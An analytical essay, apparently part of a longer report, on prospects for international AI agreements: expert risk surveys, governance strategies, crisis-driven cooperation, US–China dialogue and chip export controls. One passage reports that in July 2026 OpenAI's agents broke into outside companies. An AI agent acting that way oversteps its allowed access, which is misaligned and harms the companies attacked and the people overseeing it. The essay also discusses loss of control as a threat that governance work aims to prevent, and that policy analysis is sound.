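*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm the risk might cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

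The experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For competition between developers or states, the estimate fell from 17% to 7%. These are reductions of roughly two-fifths and three-fifths. A government can use them only to estimate how much risk might be removed if everyone made the effort, because the second scenario assumes cooperation. The researchers also described that scenario only briefly, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

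The percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts of mass death. A financial loss could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but those forecasts used a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths.

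The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to companies that supply computing power or data. A planner who used these ratings to choose whom to recruit would overlook chipmakers. A long limit on frontier AI would fail without their cooperation, even if they are not to blame for the risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal. They also put all governments in one group, so the ratings cannot show whether China's government matters more than Austria's.

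The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked about agreements more directly. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between April and June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be by 2035 on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 meant common, enforced rules that all major countries follow. More than 80% chose a score below 50, and the average was 32.

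The largest group of respondents thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely catalyst for a binding agreement among many countries. Even the most likely route may be a poor one, and CFR itself calls such a deal "a dim prospect". The sample was also narrow, drawn mostly from CFR's own members and partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old.

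*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to ranking the strategies, rating four broad approaches on four dangers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
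| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The paper rates the halt well above the other approaches and recommends it, but the ratings assume each approach is already in place. The paper lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but doesn't factor this into the ratings. Even an excellent halt can be worth less than a modest hotline if the halt has only a 5% chance of forming.

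None of these assessments estimates how likely a particular coalition is to form and keep its commitments on military AI, or how much a year of diplomacy would improve the odds. The best guide to both is still the short diplomatic record. Experts might not estimate them well, because governments' behaviour may be no easier to predict than AI's progress. Gizmodo describes earlier research in which both AI specialists and people with a record of good forecasts underestimated that progress. In 2022, for instance, the specialists expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025.

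### Does binding cooperation have to wait for a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little by letting foreigners do it. China won't let outsiders see the inner workings of its models. A severe AI crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging and briefly weakening those who would normally block an agreement.

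The argument is based on desk research, interviews and three past crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed new capital rules for banks. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly acted separately.

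Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis leads to good rules only if institutions, experts and draft agreements already exist. They want governments to write treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable uses of AI, and set up back-channels between rivals. They warn that countries left out of hurried talks after a crisis will have to live with rules that others wrote.

The financial crisis is a poor model for a military one because it hurt all the major economies at once and gave them a common interest in a remedy. If an American drone sank a Chinese frigate, only China would have lost a ship, and each government would blame the other. CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, suggests that this difference matters. More than 70% of respondents expected a serious AI accident with international repercussions to make governance more coherent, but 53% expected an acute US–China crisis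 to fragment it. The survey listed these as separate events, though a collision between American and Chinese drones could be both.

A near miss can help rivals cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into outside companies. Two months later the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The July incident may have played a part, since US officials reportedly planned to raise AI cyberattacks and misuse of AI agents in talks with China. The proposal would create a channel for notification but no binding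 rules.

Waiting for a crisis to prompt agreement is dangerous because the crisis could be the catastrophe itself. Preparing in advance is much better, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a frightening but survivable AI crisis in the next decade. Without a crisis, a broad agreement has a 2% chance of forming. After one, it has a 10% chance if nobody has prepared and a 40% chance if a draft, a channel and trained inspectors are ready. Preparation then raises the overall chance of agreement from 4.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) to 13.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%), which puts the broad measure above the 7% threshold. Most of the preparation needs only one willing government or a few researchers.

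### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Optimists can point to a series of steps by the United States and China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later their presidents promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. An AI dialogue, an incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding followed in 2026. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) counts the Geneva talks, the nuclear promise and unofficial meetings between scientists as part of an emerging pattern of cooperation.

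*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other can at least tell a normal message from a strange one. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) goes further and suggests that a shared fear may be enough to bring rivals together. It cites recent treaties on cybercrime and the oceans, but neither required an army to give up something it valued.

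Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials also see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. The later steps may also owe little to the earlier ones, since eighteen months passed between the nuclear promise and the next agreement, and a different American administration made that agreement while it was also negotiating over trade.

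Small agreements can also take the place of larger ones. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't finish a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

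The Geneva conference of November 2026 may turn out the same way. A dozen states wanted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons within a year. They got two more years of expert talks instead, and Løvold points out that the United States or Russia can still veto binding rules when those talks end. Meanwhile, governments that would rather not choose can say the issue is already being dealt with.

But a weak result can also lead to a stronger one, as happened when Canada responded to limited rules on landmines with a full ban. Like Canada, the countries leading the push for a binding protocol in 2026 are not great powers. Jurist lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

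The difference probably depends on how much of the small agreement can be reused in a larger one. An incident channel gives the United States and China staff, procedures and a shared list of dangerous events, which a verified limit would also need. A vague promise gives them little to build on. Suppose the narrow measure, if it forms, raises the broad one's chance of forming from 5% to 8%. In the earlier calculation, the narrow measure's value would rise from 2.4% to about 3.0%. If it lowered that chance to 2%, its value would fall to about 1.8%. On these numbers, the narrow measure is worth having either way, but a negotiator could improve it considerably by writing the next step and a date into the text.

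Some larger agreements need a different kind of preparation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of what would justify ending a limit. It proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to address them, though it predicts contradictory answers at first. Still, governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know what would end it.

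### Do chip restrictions help or hinder an agreement?

A restriction gives Washington something it can offer to lift. According to Stanciuc, chip controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The two governments have traded controls before, as they did over rare earths in October 2025.

An American lead in chips could also make an agreement easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over an American project. The two agree to slow down, and inspectors spend most of their time in the United States because China has much less computing to monitor. Few American politicians would want to defend such uneven inspections.

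Washington has hardly used this leverage to get limits on AI. In September 2026 the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. The leverage may also be shrinking. AsiaOne reports that in November Bessent told CNBC that China was trying to build its own chips and so had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

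Congress could make the export controls harder for a president to trade away. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Beijing would then have less reason to make concessions in exchange for chips, because a president might be unable to deliver them.

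The evidence that controls damage talks is mixed. The United States issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. China's foreign ministry said the next day that such practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Two days later Xi still met Trump, and Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI.

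Much the same had happened in October, after Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Beijing demanded that Washington reverse the order and, in the same statement, urged it to make good use of the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Beijing evidently keeps its anger over technology separate from talks that require it to give up little. A verified limit on frontier AI would require it to give up a great deal and to trust a government that tightens its rules in the week of a summit.

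If Washington decided to trade, it could license chips for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring, and stop further shipments if the monitors had to leave. But Beijing has been turning away H200 chips, and may care more about the machines that make chips. Selling those machines would be riskier, because they would keep working after an agreement collapsed.
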